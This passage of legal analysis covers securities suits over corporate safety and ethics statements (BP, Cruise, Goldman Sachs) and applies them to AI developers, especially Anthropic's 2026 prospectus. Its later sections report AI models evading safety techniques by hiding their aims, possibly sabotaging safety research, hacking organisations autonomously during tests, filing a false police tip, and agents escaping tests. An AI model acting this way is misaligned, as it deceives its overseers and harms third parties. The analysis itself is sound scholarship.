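Prosecutors had less success with the same theory. In 2015 a jury convicted Blankenship of conspiring to violate mine safety rules but acquitted him of charges that he had lied to investors and the SEC. Those charges concerned statements issued after the explosion, including one that Massey "strived" to follow all regulations. Prosecutors had to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, and a claim about a company's efforts is difficult to disprove.

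### BP's progress reports

In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. BP asked a panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to review its process safety, the prevention of disasters such as explosions and leaks. The panel made its recommendations in January 2007, and BP promised to carry them out. Tony Hayward, who became chief executive that May, said he would "focus on safety like a laser". On 20 April 2010, BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Eleven people died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days.

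Judge Ellison of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas dismissed investors' claims about BP's general commitment to safety in *In re BP P.L.C. Securities Litigation* (2012), because nobody could measure "progress" in the abstract. But he let investors sue over statements that BP was making progress on the Baker Panel's recommendations, because the court could measure BP's progress against them. The panel had told BP to match its message with its policies and actions, and the investors had plausibly alleged that BP failed to do so.

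Repetition also counted against BP, because its executives had mentioned the recommendations so often that investors could conclude BP was already complying with them. A company that keeps repeating a promise to improve can therefore end up making a claim about the present.

The two groups of statements were hard to tell apart. Ellison cited an October 2007 press release, in which the head of BP America claimed "real progress", as an example of both. Whether a sentence referred to the Baker Panel could depend on how much of the surrounding text a judge considered.

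Ellison also distinguished between statements about risk and statements about capability. He dismissed the claim over BP's statement that it could "take on and manage risk", because an accident does not prove that a company was failing to manage its risks, and investors know that deepwater drilling is dangerous. But BP had also told a federal agency that it and its contractors could recover about 491,721 barrels of oil a day after a spill. The spill was roughly 60,000 barrels a day, and BP could not contain it. Investors could sue over the recovery figure even though BP had given it to a regulator, because the filing was public. An AI developer that files a safety report with a government agency could face the same kind of claim if the report is published.

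### Every site except the rented ones

In response to the Baker Panel, BP created a safety programme called the Operating Management System. Hayward wrote in BP's 2008 annual review that the system governed "every BP project, site, operation and facility". But on rigs that BP rented, the owner's safety system applied instead. BP compared the owner's system with its own standards and asked for changes if it found gaps. In early 2010, BP was using rented rigs, including the Deepwater Horizon, on six of the seven wells it was working on in the Gulf.

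BP argued that its programme did cover these rigs, though in a different way. In 2013 Ellison held that investors could plausibly have been misled, because one system for every site sounds much more impressive than several systems run by other companies. He dismissed four vaguer statements, including one that the programme would provide "a blueprint for safety". He also dismissed Hayward's remark that BP had begun to implement the system "across all of BP's operations", although that remark is hard to distinguish from the statement about every site.

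AI developers could easily make BP's mistake. A company might tell investors that its safety framework applies to "every model" while exempting models that only its own staff use. It could reply that other safeguards cover those models, but investors might reasonably have expected the same tests for all of them.

One of the statements that survived was partly a forecast. BP had written in 2007 that the system would apply to all operations by the end of 2010. The 1995 law has a "safe harbour" that protects a forecast if the company adds meaningful warnings or if investors cannot prove that the speaker knew it was false. Ellison held that this could protect BP's predicted date, but not its description of a system that it had apparently already designed. A developer's pledge to apply new safeguards next year would probably be treated the same way, so the safe harbour might protect the developer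 if it missed the deadline, but not if it gave a false account of the safeguards.

The evidence of Hayward's scienter was mixed. He chaired the committee that had approved the system and discussed its limits. But internal documents described the system in much the same words he used in public, which suggests that he may have believed what he said. Ellison let the claim proceed but warned that Hayward might well win unless more evidence emerged.

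### The damages problem

Investors who bought shares before the spill tried to bring these claims as a class. They argued that BP had understated the risk of a disaster that then happened, and they sought to recover most of the fall in the share price that followed the spill. Ellison refused to certify the class because that recovery would overcompensate many of them, and the appeals court agreed.

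To explain the problem, Higginbotham supposed that BP put the risk of a major spill at 0.5% when it was really 2%. A pension fund that avoids any company with a risk above 1% would not have bought the shares if it had known the truth, so it would have a good claim to the whole fall in price. A bolder fund might have bought them anyway, at a slightly lower price.

If a spill would cut the share price by $30 (an invented figure), the expected loss is 15 cents a share if the risk of a spill is 0.5% and 60 cents if it is 2%. The bolder fund therefore overpaid by about 45 cents a share, so giving it the full $30 would be a windfall.

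The investors' method of calculating damages could not separate the two kinds of buyer. The investors argued that some of them would have refused to own BP shares at all if they had known the risk. That argument also weakened the presumption of reliance, which assumes that people trade on price.

Investors who bought after the spill began had a simpler case. BP had said about 5,000 barrels a day were leaking, while its internal estimates were much higher. These buyers had all paid too much for the same reason, so the court let them sue as a class, and BP settled with them for $175 million in 2016. In 2012 it had agreed to pay the SEC $525 million over the same understatement.

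Investors would find it difficult to recover substantial damages in any suit over an AI developer's statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that understated a small chance of disaster may have inflated its share price only slightly, so the damages before any disaster would be small. After a disaster, investors would have to show which of them would have refused to buy the shares if they had known the true risk. Large funds with written limits on risk could sue individually, but most small shareholders could not afford to.

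### Cruise's driverless cars

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then drove on, dragging her about 20 feet. GM's investors sued over what Cruise and GM had said about the technology before the crash and what Cruise told the press afterwards.

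In March 2025 Judge Shalina Kumar of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan ruled on the companies' motions to dismiss *In re General Motors Company Securities Litigation*. She rejected the investors' argument that "fully driverless" was false because remote staff often helped the cars. GM had repeatedly explained that the phrase meant no safety driver was in the car, and both Cruise and the press had disclosed the remote staff.

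But Cruise's former chief executive Dan Ammann had also said that the cars operated with "the human out of the loop". Kumar held that a reasonable investor could take this to mean that no human was involved, and the companies did not dispute that humans were involved. The court declined to dismiss the claims based on that phrase, according to Alston & Bird (2025), a law firm. Another firm, Cooley (2026), concludes that technical jargon can count against the company that uses it.

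AI developers use similar terms. If a company tells investors that its model is "aligned" or its agents are "sandboxed", a judge will probably look at how the company has defined the word elsewhere. A consistent public definition would help the company even if ordinary people understand the word differently.

Kumar also allowed claims over some descriptions of the cars as "Level 4", an industry term for a high degree of automation. Claims over statements that Cruise was technically ready to make money survived because the companies had challenged them too late.

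The claims about the crash also survived. Cruise had told reporters that its car stopped after the impact but did not mention the dragging. Kumar found it plausible that Cruise and its co-founder Kyle Vogt did this intentionally "to cover up the truth", according to Bloomberg Law's *GM's Cruise Must Battle Investors' Driverless Vehicle Claims* (2025).

In February 2026 she dismissed the remaining claims against GM and its executives because other people had made the statements still at issue, according to *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026) by Paul, Weiss, which represented GM. The claims against Cruise and its former executives continued, and in late May the investors asked to proceed as a class, according to Law360's *Shamoon, et al v. General Motors Company et al*. A large technology company that invests in an AI developer might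 escape liability in the same way if it does not repeat the developer's claims.

### The penalties for an incomplete report

A federal order required Cruise to report crashes to NHTSA, the US road safety agency, but the company's reports left out the dragging. Cruise agreed to pay the agency $1.5 million. It also paid $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement with the Justice Department, in which it admitted submitting a false report, and $112,500 to a California regulator. GM and Cruise told Kumar that the agreement with prosecutors did not help the investors' case (Chiem, 2024, *GM, Cruise Say DPA Has No Bearing On Securities Fraud Suit*).

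According to Fortune (2024), an outside law firm hired to investigate concluded that Cruise's staff had not intentionally deceived regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" mentality. That finding may help Cruise defend itself against the investors, but it did not prevent the penalties. A company required to file a complete report can break the law without intending to deceive anyone.

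Cruise's fines came to about $2.1 million, a trivial sum for a business once valued at $30 billion. Losing permission to operate hurt the company much more. California suspended its driverless permits three weeks after the crash, Cruise recalled its whole fleet of 950 cars, and GM stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. AI developers hold no comparable permit that a regulator could suspend.

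### What survived and what failed

| Case | Investors could sue over | Investors could not sue over | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massey | A falling injury rate; being an "industry leader in safety" | Nothing dismissed at this stage | Massey corrected the rate itself, and federal data contradicted the slogan |
| BP, progress | Progress on the Baker Panel's recommendations | A general commitment to safety | A published list to measure against |
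| BP, safety system | A system governing "every BP project, site, operation and facility" | "A blueprint for safety" | The word "every" |
| BP, spills | Ability to recover 491,721 barrels a day | Ability to "take on and manage risk" | A number that events contradicted |
| Cruise | "The human out of the loop" | "Fully driverless" | GM had publicly explained the second phrase |

### Exaggerated claims about AI

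The SEC's AI cases have so far concerned companies that exaggerated their use of AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a total of $400,000 over false claims about using AI to manage or advise on clients' money. Those cases were brought under investment adviser law, which does not always require scienter. In April 2025 the SEC sued the founder of Nate, a shopping app, who had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases when workers overseas were doing it by hand. Nate was a private company, so staying off the stock market does not exempt AI developers from Rule 10b-5. Lawsuits by investors are more common. *AI-related securities litigation* (2026), a study by the consulting firm CRA, counted 87 class actions with AI-related claims from 2021 to March 2026, including 23 in 2024 and 21 in 2025. Claims about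 sales or demand appeared in 67 of the 87, and claims about exaggerated capabilities in 37. None of CRA's eight categories is about safety pledges.

### When a safety claim becomes a securities case

Investors have the best chance of winning a lawsuit over a safety claim when the claim is specific, the company repeats it, it concerns the core of the business and internal records contradict it. Repetition and a link to profits matter more when the claim is vague. The lawsuit over Massey's slogans would probably have failed if the company had not kept telling investors that safety made its mines profitable. Investors could sue over BP's figure for oil recovery, which appeared in a regulatory filing rather than a publicity campaign, because it was precise and badly wrong.

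Internal records are the hardest evidence to obtain, since investors usually need them before a court will order the company to produce anything. Massey's investors used testimony to Congress and government inspection data. BP's used sworn testimony from other lawsuits over the spill, and GM's used information from former employees and the outside law firm's report. In each case, much of the evidence became public only because people had been hurt. An AI developer that skips a promised test without causing an accident may therefore be safe from investor lawsuits unless an employee comes forward or a regulator publishes what it finds.

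A statement such as "we test every new model for dangerous capabilities before release" would be specific enough to support a securities fraud claim. If the developer repeated it to investors while executives received reports of untested releases, the investors could probably show falsity and scienter. They would then have to show that the tests mattered to the company's value. That would be easy if banks and hospitals chose the developer for its safety record, and much harder if customers cared mainly about price and performance.

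## Goldman Sachs and Hewlett-Packard: ethical principles in securities suits

Many AI developers publish statements of values, which are much vaguer than claims about testing. The closest equivalents in older securities cases are corporate codes of ethics and business principles. Hewlett-Packard (HP) got a suit over its code dismissed early because the court considered the code aspirational. Goldman Sachs could not get a suit over its principles dismissed, but after more than a decade it persuaded an appeals court that the principles had not affected its share price.

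### Hewlett-Packard's code of ethics

The public learned in 2006 that investigators working for HP had impersonated directors and journalists to get their phone records. HP revised and promoted its code of ethics, and its chief executive, Mark Hurd, publicly endorsed it. Hurd resigned in August 2010. HP said he had broken the code, partly through inaccurate expense reports that concealed a close personal relationship with a contractor. HP's shares fell about 8% on the next trading day.

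Shareholders sued under Rule 10b-5, arguing that HP had misled them by advertising high ethical standards while its chief executive was violating them. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld the dismissal in 2017. It found no material misrepresentation or misleading omission, and added that the statements would have been immaterial anyway, according to Justia's *Retail Wholesale Union v. Hewlett-Packard Co* (2017).

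In the Hewlett-Packard case, the Ninth Circuit called a code of ethics "inherently aspirational". A code sets standards for employees without assuring investors that everyone always meets them. If it did give that assurance, almost any misconduct at a company with a code would become securities fraud. The D&O Diary's *Ninth Circuit Ethics Code Violations Insufficient State Securities Law Claim* (2017) explains that many companies adopted codes in response to SEC disclosure rules. Companies therefore had little choice about having one, and it would be odd to punish them for publishing a document that their regulator expected.

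This last reason is weaker for an AI developer's mission statement, because no SEC rule pushes a company to say it puts humanity's safety first. But the main reason still applies, since a mission statement also describes what the company hopes to do.

The HP ruling leaves room for a suit against a company that promotes its ethics while continuing the misconduct it claims to have dealt with. If HP had still been obtaining phone records by deception in 2009, it would have been hiding a specific fact from investors when it promoted its reformed code. The suit instead concerned Hurd's expenses, which had nothing to do with the earlier scandal. In 2015 a New York judge let investors sue the Brazilian oil company Petrobras over its ethics statements, partly because the company had repeatedly used them to reassure the market about its integrity. An AI developer would run a similar risk if, after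 its agents escaped from a test, it told investors that the incident had renewed its commitment to safe testing but then kept testing behind the same weak barriers.

### Goldman Sachs and the mortgage deals

Between 2007 and 2010, Goldman told its shareholders that "Our clients' interests always come first" and "Integrity and honesty are at the heart of our business." It also wrote in the risk factors of its annual filings that it had "extensive procedures and controls" for spotting and handling conflicts of interest. Goldman had many such conflicts because it sold investments to clients while trading for itself.

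On 16 April 2010 the SEC sued Goldman over Abacus, an investment whose value depended on risky home loans. The SEC alleged that Goldman had not told buyers that a hedge fund, Paulson & Co., had helped choose the assets behind it. It also alleged that Goldman had said Paulson was betting on the investment to succeed, when the fund was betting on it to fail. Goldman's shares fell 12.79%, from $184.27 to $160.70. They fell another 9.39% after the Wall Street Journal reported a Justice Department investigation, and 4.52% in June after reports that the SEC was looking into a second deal.

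Goldman paid $550 million to settle the Abacus case. It acknowledged that its marketing materials were incomplete but neither admitted nor denied the SEC's allegations. The other two investigations led to no further action. Shareholders claimed to have lost more than $13 billion, according to the federal appeals court's final ruling on the class, *Ark. Tchr. Ret. Sys. v. Goldman Sachs Grp., Inc.* (2d Cir. 2023).

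In 2012 the trial judge dismissed the claims over some of Goldman's vaguest statements but kept these, because they were not obviously unimportant to a reasonable investor. The two sides then spent years arguing over whether the shareholders could sue as a class. To do so, the shareholders needed the presumption of reliance, which Goldman could rebut by proving that its statements had no price impact, meaning no effect on the share price.

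### How a statement can hold up a price

Nobody disputed that Goldman's share price had failed to rise noticeably when it made these statements. The shareholders argued that the statements had kept the price from falling. Their theory, which lawyers call price maintenance or inflation maintenance, works like this:

1. Investors already believe something good about a company, such as that it manages its conflicts well, and the share price reflects that belief.
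2. The company falsely confirms the belief. The price stays the same because investors have heard nothing new.
3. If the company had told the truth, the price would have fallen. The false statement therefore kept it too high, and people who bought shares overpaid.
4. Nobody can observe a fall that did not happen, so the shareholders estimate it from the fall that came when the truth emerged.

The fourth step works well only if the later news contradicts the earlier statement. The Second Circuit gave the example of a carmaker that says its best-selling car passed all its safety tests. If the press then reports that the car failed several crash tests, the fall in the share price is a good measure of what the lie was worth. If the carmaker had said only that it strives to make its cars roadworthy and has an elaborate testing protocol, news of the failed tests might cause the same fall, but it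 would not show that the protocol did not exist or that the company wasn't trying.

The US Supreme Court accepted this point in June 2021. It said that the inference "starts to break down" when a general statement and a specific revelation do not match, because the revelation is then less likely to have corrected the statement. All nine justices agreed that the generality of a statement is important evidence about price impact, according to Willamette Law Online's *Goldman Sachs Group, Inc. v. Arkansas Teacher Retirement System* (2021). A judge must consider this evidence before approving a class, even though it also bears on materiality, which the judge must not decide until later. The court also held, by six votes to three, that the company has to prove there was no price impact.

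The Supreme Court did not decide whether the price maintenance theory is sound. Law professor John Coffee told Law360 (2021) that lower courts would probably treat it as established anyway. Another professor, Jill Fisch, said the ruling would not really make class actions harder to bring. Her prediction proved wrong for Goldman's shareholders.

In August 2023 the Second Circuit ended the shareholders' class action against Goldman. The trial judge had asked what would have happened if Goldman had disclosed the "details and severity" of its misconduct, which would obviously have lowered the share price. The appeals court ruled that judges should instead replace the false statement with an equally general true one and ask whether that would have moved the price.

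Goldman's best evidence was a review of 880 reports by financial analysts, none of which mentioned the disputed statements. Analysts did care how Goldman handled conflicts, but they seemed to judge this from its record and from what executives told them. Judge Richard Sullivan agreed with the result but preferred the simpler evidence that the press had reported on Goldman's conflicts on 36 earlier dates without a measurable reaction in the share price.

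### An AI company's 10% fall

Suppose an AI developer's shares trade at $200. Its annual report includes the sentence "Safety guides everything we do", and the price does not move. A year later, a newspaper reports that the company released three models without running its tests for dangerous capabilities. The shares fall 10%, to $180, on a day when the rest of the market is flat.

The $20 fall, which shareholders would like to claim in full, reflects much more than the news that safety does not guide everything the company does. Investors now also expect lawsuits, cancelled contracts and perhaps a delay to the next model. An equally general but true statement would have been "Safety is one of our priorities, and we sometimes put speed first," which many investors probably assumed already. If that statement would have lowered the price by only $1, the false one explains a twentieth of the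 fall.

Even that dollar would be hard to detect. If the shares typically move 2% a day, an effect of 0.5% can't be distinguished from ordinary price movements, and the experts would have to argue from analysts' reports, as they did in Goldman's case.

Now suppose the annual report had said, "We ran our full set of dangerous-capability tests on every model before release." The true version, "We skipped the tests on three models", is close to the newspaper's headline, so the fall in the share price is a much better estimate of how much the lie had inflated it. The shareholders still might not recover the full amount. If the same article revealed that the company had lost a large contract for unrelated reasons, and this caused $4 of the fall, $16 would remain. Anyone who bought before the first untested release would recover nothing, because the claim was true when they bought.

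| | "Safety guides everything we do" | "We ran our full set of dangerous-capability tests on every model" |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the share price | $20 | $20 |
| Part the statement can explain | $1 | $16 |
| Total loss on 50 million affected shares | $50 million | $800 million |

Much of what AI developers tell investors will fall between these two sentences. A filing might mention "extensive procedures" for reducing the risks of the company's models, much as Goldman did for conflicts. The Second Circuit thought such language too general to require a company to disclose its specific failures. It contrasted Goldman's language with the more specific statements of JinkoSolar, a Chinese solar panel maker that had described its pollution equipment and round-the-clock monitoring teams. A developer that tells investors how it monitors its agents and who does the monitoring gives them much more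 to rely on.

### Whether investors care about principles

Goldman's own filings suggest that ethical statements matter. The company called its reputation one of its most important assets and said that serving clients well led to its own success. Clients will stop using a bank they think is cheating them, so investors need to know whether the clients' trust is justified. Shareholders may ignore another assurance of integrity because they expect it, but they would notice if Goldman wrote, "We sometimes put our own interests ahead of our clients'." That statement is as general as the assurance, but it might have lost the bank a lot of business.

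On this view, the 880 reports prove less than they seem to, because analysts rarely comment on something they take for granted. The ruling also makes a general lie safer for a company than a specific one. Investor advocates warned before the Supreme Court's decision that a win for Goldman could let companies "off the leash", according to Retirement Income Journal's *At the Supreme Court, a stress test of ‘best interest’ promises*.

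The usual reply is that a company's reputation can matter a great deal while its statements about that reputation matter very little. *What's a Nice Company like Goldman Sachs Doing in the Supreme Court?* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2021) argues that an honest statement from Goldman would have been that it sometimes sells products it might not choose to invest in itself. Investors knew this about banks, so the share price would barely have moved. The rest of the fall in price reflected a loss to the firm, which shareholders would have suffered even if Goldman had never mentioned its principles. *Price Inflation and Price Maintenance* (2025), a law journal article, objects that the theory lets one company's shareholders sue when another's, with similar losses, cannot. The article proposes requiring proof that the fraud distorted the price and limiting damages to that distortion.

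The two sides have proposed very different versions of what Goldman could honestly have said. The answer depends mostly on which version a judge picks, which is a serious weakness in the Second Circuit's test. The reply is convincing about damages, because nobody should recover $20 for a lie that was worth $1. It is less convincing as a reason to end the case, since a small effect on the price is still an effect.

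An AI developer that markets itself as more careful than its competitors could be more exposed than Goldman was. If analysts wrote that banks choose the company for its safety principles, and quoted its mission statement as the reason, the company could hardly argue that nobody relied on the statement. It could still make that argument, as Goldman did, if analysts cited its test results or record of incidents instead.

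### After the Goldman ruling

*A Look Back at 'Goldman Sachs'* (2024) reports that "just about everyone on the defense side cites Goldman Sachs," particularly when a harmful event has followed a company's reassuring statement. The argument often fails, but The D&O Diary's review of 2025 rulings found that the only successful challenges to price impact were based on a mismatch between the company's statement and the later corrective disclosure.

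Shareholders might try to avoid the problem by suing over what a company left out. Courts can presume reliance on an omission without asking about the share price, because nobody can prove that they relied on silence. But in August 2025 another federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, limited this presumption to cases primarily about omissions, according to Paul, Weiss' *Sixth Circuit Raises the Bar for Class Certification* (2025). If a developer praised its safety culture while hiding that it had skipped tests, the case would involve both statements and omissions, so its shareholders might not be able to use the presumption.

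Courts also disagree about how close the match must be. The Ninth Circuit allowed a class action against the property website Zillow over its business of buying and reselling homes. Bloomberg Law's *Zillow’s Appeal of Investor Class Status Stumbles Before Court* reports that one judge told Zillow's lawyer at the hearing, "I'm not really sure why you think there's a mismatch." Zillow Group (2026) argued in a June 2026 petition to the Supreme Court that the Ninth Circuit requires only that the statement and the later news concern the same general subject and that the share price then falls. SIFMA (2026), a securities industry trade association, and other business groups supported the petition, arguing that this standard lets shareholders form a class without any price impact.

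Zillow and its allies have an interest in making the standard sound lax, and the ruling against Zillow is not binding precedent. But the disagreement matters for AI because OpenAI, Anthropic and several other developers are based in California, where the Ninth Circuit's decisions apply. Shareholders who sued there over a statement of values would probably lose at the start under the HP ruling. If they sued over a specific claim about testing, they might form a class more easily there than in New York.

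## Anthropic's prospectus and liability for what it says about risk

Investors sued Massey, BP and Goldman Sachs under Rule 10b-5, so they had to show that someone at the company meant to deceive them or was reckless about the truth. People who bought Anthropic's shares in November 2026 can also sue under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which can make a company liable for an honest mistake.

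Anthropic filed its registration statement, which includes the prospectus, on 26 October. The SEC declared it effective on 18 November, and on the same day Anthropic (2026) announced a price of $83 a share for 980 million shares, or $81.3 billion in total. The company sold all but about 24 million of the shares. Trading began on Nasdaq on 19 November.

### What Section 11 adds

| | Rule 10b-5 | Section 11 |
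|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | Any statement that reaches investors | The registration statement, judged on the day it took effect |
| Intent | Investors must prove intent or recklessness | Irrelevant to the company's liability |
| Reliance | Investors must prove it, or use the presumption for widely traded shares | Usually unnecessary |
| Which shares | Any shares bought or sold at a distorted price | Only shares issued under the registration statement |
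| Forecasts | The 1995 safe harbour can protect them | No safe harbour in an initial offering |
| Silence | Only if it makes another statement misleading | Also if SEC rules required the company to speak |
| Cause of the loss | Investors must prove it | The company must disprove it |

The last row would have mattered a great deal to Goldman's shareholders. Suppose an investor bought Anthropic shares at the offering price of $83, the prospectus contained a false claim about safety testing, and the price has dropped to $60 by the time of the lawsuit. The investor can claim $23 a share, minus any part of the fall that Anthropic proves had other causes. Someone who paid $100 on Nasdaq can also claim only $23, because the law measures the loss from the offering price. If the shares never fall below $83, the investor has no claim. By early December, Anthropic's shares had traded for just over two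 weeks.

Directors, underwriters (the banks that sold the shares) and the officers who signed the document are also liable, unless they prove that they investigated reasonably and believed its statements were true. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, two of Anthropic's underwriters, therefore had a financial reason to check its safety claims before the sale, whereas enforcers such as the FTC usually start checking only after something has gone wrong.

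Buyers must also trace their shares to the registration statement. In Slack v. Pirani (2023), an investor had bought 250,000 shares in the messaging company Slack, which had listed 118 million registered and 165 million unregistered shares on the same day. He could not tell which kind he had. The US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Section 11 covers only registered shares.

Anthropic's buyers are in a better position, at least at first. In an ordinary offering, employees and early investors usually agree not to sell for several months, so nearly every share on the market comes from the offering. Once those holders start selling, someone who buys on Nasdaq can rarely prove that a share came from the offering. The problem could be severe in Anthropic's case, because at the $2 trillion valuation mentioned in Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*, the offering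 is only about 4% of the company. A pension fund that bought directly from the underwriters could still sue, but a small investor who bought in 2027 probably could not.

Anthropic also loses the safe harbour that protected some of BP's forecasts, because Congress excluded initial public offerings from it. This matters less than it seems to, because judges had already developed a rule that a forecast is not misleading if specific warnings accompany it. That rule still applies, and Anthropic supplied plenty of warnings.

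Section 11 claims expire no later than three years after the offering, and a prospectus statement that was true on 18 November does not become false because of later events. If Anthropic weakens a safeguard in 2028, shareholders will have to sue under Rule 10b-5 over statements it made after the prospectus.

### Opinions and silence

Much of what a developer can say about catastrophic risk is opinion. In the leading case, Omnicare (2015), a company that supplied drugs to nursing homes had said in a registration statement that it believed its contracts were legal, and the government later sued it over kickbacks. The US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But investors can sue if the company did not hold the opinion, if the sentence contains a false fact, or if the company left out something about the basis for its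 opinion that a reasonable investor would expect to know. A company that says "we believe our conduct is lawful" without having asked a lawyer could be liable on the last ground.

The court did not require companies to report every internal disagreement. If six senior lawyers approve a contract and one junior lawyer has doubts, the company may leave out the doubts. Anthropic's internal disagreement is harder to dismiss. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that a researcher resigned in September, warning that AI developers were "gambling with our lives", and that a colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%. Before the filing, the website The State of AI argued that if Anthropic underplayed the risk, a serving leader of its alignment research (research on making AI systems act as their developers intend) would be contradicting it in public. The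 company would be expected to consult that person.

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. An investor might argue that the prospectus's word "could" is misleading for a risk that large, much as Massey's "from time to time" was misleading about constant safety violations. Anthropic's best answer is that Amodei gave the estimate in public, so the company hid nothing. The prospectus also acknowledges that people "within our organization" share the concern.

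Macquarie v. Moab Partners (2024) concerned a company that owned storage tanks for a high-sulphur fuel and did not tell investors that a coming international limit on sulphur threatened its business. The US Supreme Court held unanimously that a pure omission, in which a company says nothing about a subject, does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements. But the court noted that Section 11 does cover omissions of facts that a company was required to state. SEC rules require a prospectus to discuss the main factors that make the investment risky.

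If Anthropic had known in October about a serious undisclosed escape by one of its agents and left it out of the prospectus, buyers could sue over the omission. If a similar escape happened next year and Anthropic said nothing relevant, buyers probably could not sue. If Anthropic instead said its agents were securely contained, they could sue over a half-truth.

### What Anthropic tells investors

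The risk factors run to 69,800 words, about 30% of the filing (Chakravorti, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, 2026). Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it or let it act with a high degree of autonomy. It also says its most capable models have already shown abilities that could help someone develop chemical or biological weapons (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026).

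Some of the less dramatic warnings are more informative. Nolan reports that Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could sabotage the work meant to detect it. Anthropic adds that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by hiding what they are trying to do, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It also warns that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) reports that the company also warns that models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place.

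*Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic lists the FTC's inquiry among its disputes with the federal government. The company says its public positions on AI safety could lead to investigations or to enforcement that competitors would not face, but it expects to keep taking such positions.

Anthropic also tells shareholders that safety may cost them money. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company explains that it is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A separate trust, whose members are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, can generally elect a majority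 of the board. A shareholder who complains that Anthropic delayed a profitable model for safety reasons will have trouble claiming that the company hid this risk.

The same structure lets shareholders challenge the company for being too careless. Under Delaware law, holders of $2 million of a listed public benefit corporation's shares (about 24,100 Anthropic shares at $83) can sue to enforce the balancing duty without having to show that the company made a false statement. But directors usually win if they were informed, had no conflict of interest and made a decision that some sensible person might approve, so a lawsuit would succeed only in an extreme case.

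Section 11 mostly does not cover Anthropic's safety framework. The April 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the policy as a "voluntary framework", and Anthropic published it on its website, not as part of the offering. Buyers could sue under Section 11 if the prospectus misdescribes the framework, but not over a false sentence that appears only in the framework.

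Commentators disagree about how frank the filing is. Nolan calls its risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. He notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. This wording has a legal advantage, because "concerns have been raised" describes what other people think and is true whatever the danger is. If Anthropic had given its own estimate, investors could have asked what it was based on.

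Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators but will slow its development only as part of an industry-wide effort. If so, the prospectus contains a more limited promise than investors might have inferred from the company's public support for slowing down.

### Warnings about things that have already happened

A warning can mislead. If a company says a fire "could" damage its factory when the factory burned down last week, every word is true, but investors will think the factory is still standing.

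Facebook learned in 2015 that Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained its users' data, but for more than two years afterward it told investors only that someone "may" misuse such data. The SEC alleged that this presented a real event as hypothetical, and Facebook paid $100 million in 2019 to settle the case without admitting or denying the allegation.

Investors sued separately under Rule 10b-5, and in 2023 the Ninth Circuit let their claims about the risk factors proceed. Facebook had warned that misuse could harm its business, and it argued that it did not yet know whether the misuse would do so. The majority thought this did not matter, because investors could still conclude from the warning that no such misuse had occurred. A dissenting judge read the warning as a statement only about future harm to the business, not about Facebook's past record. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear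 Facebook's appeal, then dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question. The ruling therefore remains binding in federal courts in California, where Anthropic is based.

Anthropic's lawyers seem to have drafted with this rule in mind. The company tells investors about problems that already exist, writing that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented" and that its public positions "have attracted, and may continue to attract" criticism from politicians.

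Anthropic is less careful in another warning, where it writes that advanced systems "could" take harmful actions "independently and at scale without human intervention". By the time it filed, the company had disclosed that its models hacked three organisations on their own during tests. ABC News reports that police in Philadelphia had also said an Anthropic model submitted a false tip in a homicide investigation. Someone who read only that warning might think nothing of the kind had happened.

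Anthropic could reply that three hacks are not harm "at scale" and that the sentence is about more advanced systems. The first point is reasonable, but it resembles Facebook's argument that the harm it had warned about was still in the future. Anthropic has two better defences. A court would read the sentence together with the rest of the prospectus, so any description of the hacks elsewhere in it would help the company. Also, a buyer who knew the truth cannot recover under Section 11. Anthropic would have to prove that the buyer knew, but that should be easy if the buyer was a professional investor who followed news about the company, because Anthropic had announced the hacks in July and they received a lot of attention.

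Anthropic would therefore probably win a case over this warning. Its warning about internal use could carry more legal risk, because outsiders cannot see that use. The company says that misaligned behaviour by models it uses internally "could" introduce vulnerabilities into its systems or into the training of future models. If its records showed that a model had already done this in August, and the prospectus did not mention it, the case would be much more like Facebook's.

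### Whether the law rewards disclaimers

Suppose two developers go public after each skipped dangerous-capability tests on three models. One says in its prospectus that it tests every model for dangerous capabilities before release, while the other says it may skip such tests whenever competition requires. Both took the same risk with other people's safety, but the first developer's investors have a good claim under Section 11 and the second's have almost none.

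The main objection to relying on securities law is that a company can satisfy it by promising less, because the law is meant to ensure that investors know what they are buying. The 69,800 words of warnings make Anthropic harder to sue without requiring it to do anything differently. Anthropic also warns investors that its statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", and that possibility gives its lawyers a reason to discourage such statements.

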